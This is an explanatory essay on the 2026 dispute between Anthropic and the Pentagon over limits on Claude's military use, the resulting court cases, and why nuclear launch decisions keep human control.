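Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested whether a company could limit military use of its model when the government objected. The US military was already using Anthropic's model Claude, including in Maven. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons was stricter than American policy, since Directive 3000.09 does not ban any weapon.

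Anthropic refused because of concerns about reliability. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but said that today's most advanced AI was not reliable enough to power them. This argument would no longer justify the limit if tests showed that a later model was reliable enough, whereas Asaro's argument about the right to a human decision would still apply.

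The government's case rests on who should set the limits on military AI. The June order requires agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, or disable or secretly change it. A supplier that switched off software during a battle could get soldiers killed, and voters cannot remove a company's executives. But refusing in advance to sell a product for a certain use is different, because the military can plan around a refusal. Nguyen, a former National Security Agency official writing with Horowitz, notes that the dispute did not settle whether the company, the president, the courts or Congress has the authority to set the limits. Nguyen and Horowitz both want Congress involved.

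The Pentagon would probably have lost little immediate capability by accepting Anthropic's limit. The Congressional Research Service found no public evidence that the Pentagon uses Claude or any comparable model inside autonomous weapons. It may have lost more by refusing the limit, because it lost access to a leading company's technology. The limit also would not have prevented the deaths in Minab, because people formally approved that strike and Claude's role in Maven was to support them.

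In March, Hegseth declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, and the company challenged the decision in two courts. A judge in San Francisco blocked a wider government ban later that month. In April, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend Hegseth's declaration, although it thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). MeriTalk reported that, as a result, Anthropic could work with other agencies but not on Pentagon contracts.

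At a hearing in May, two of the appeals court's three judges questioned whether they could overrule Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). In late August a judge ruled for Anthropic and blocked the blacklist. Axios expected the government to appeal, and the Washington case was still open. Neither case will settle whether Claude is reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The June order also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policy, which gives other suppliers a financial reason not to copy Anthropic.

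### Why nuclear launch is different

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was not legally binding and included no inspections. The two rival countries reached this agreement even though they cannot agree on a treaty about autonomous drones.

The risk of false alarms is one reason. Suppose that a warning system wrongly reports a nuclear attack once every ten years, and that a real attack would come once in 1,000 years. A machine that launched at every warning would be wrong 100 times out of 101, and each mistake could kill millions, whereas a Phalanx that fires at a false target usually just wastes ammunition.

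Human control also takes away less capability with nuclear weapons than with conventional ones. A country with missile submarines at sea can still retaliate hours after an attack, so it doesn't need to match a machine's speed. A president makes one decision, while reviewers in a conventional war may face 1,000 targets in a day. Each government also gains directly from the other's restraint, because a mistaken launch by the other would hit its own cities. With conventional weapons, much of the benefit of careful control goes to civilians on the enemy's side. The nuclear agreement therefore shows that states will keep human control when it protects them and takes away little capability, which is only weak evidence that they would accept a large loss of capability to protect others.

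The American commitment is less secure than the agreement suggests. DiNapoli quotes a 2024 White House framework that barred agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to the president's nuclear decisions. Trump's June order cancelled the Biden memorandum that the framework accompanied, along with its "associated guidance", so the order appears to have cancelled this rule too. Other nuclear policies may still require a human in the loop. The Senate committee's draft would ban AI by law from making launch decisions, but the Arms Control Association notes that it omits a proposed ban on using AI to select nuclear targets.

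Human approval of a launch can also become a formality. A president who feared losing land-based missiles to an incoming attack might have only minutes to decide, and would depend on reports from warning software. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that states must turn the broad principle of human launch authority into practical safeguards. One is to require confirmation from both satellites and ground radar, as is American practice, so that a fault in one system is less likely to mislead the decision-maker.
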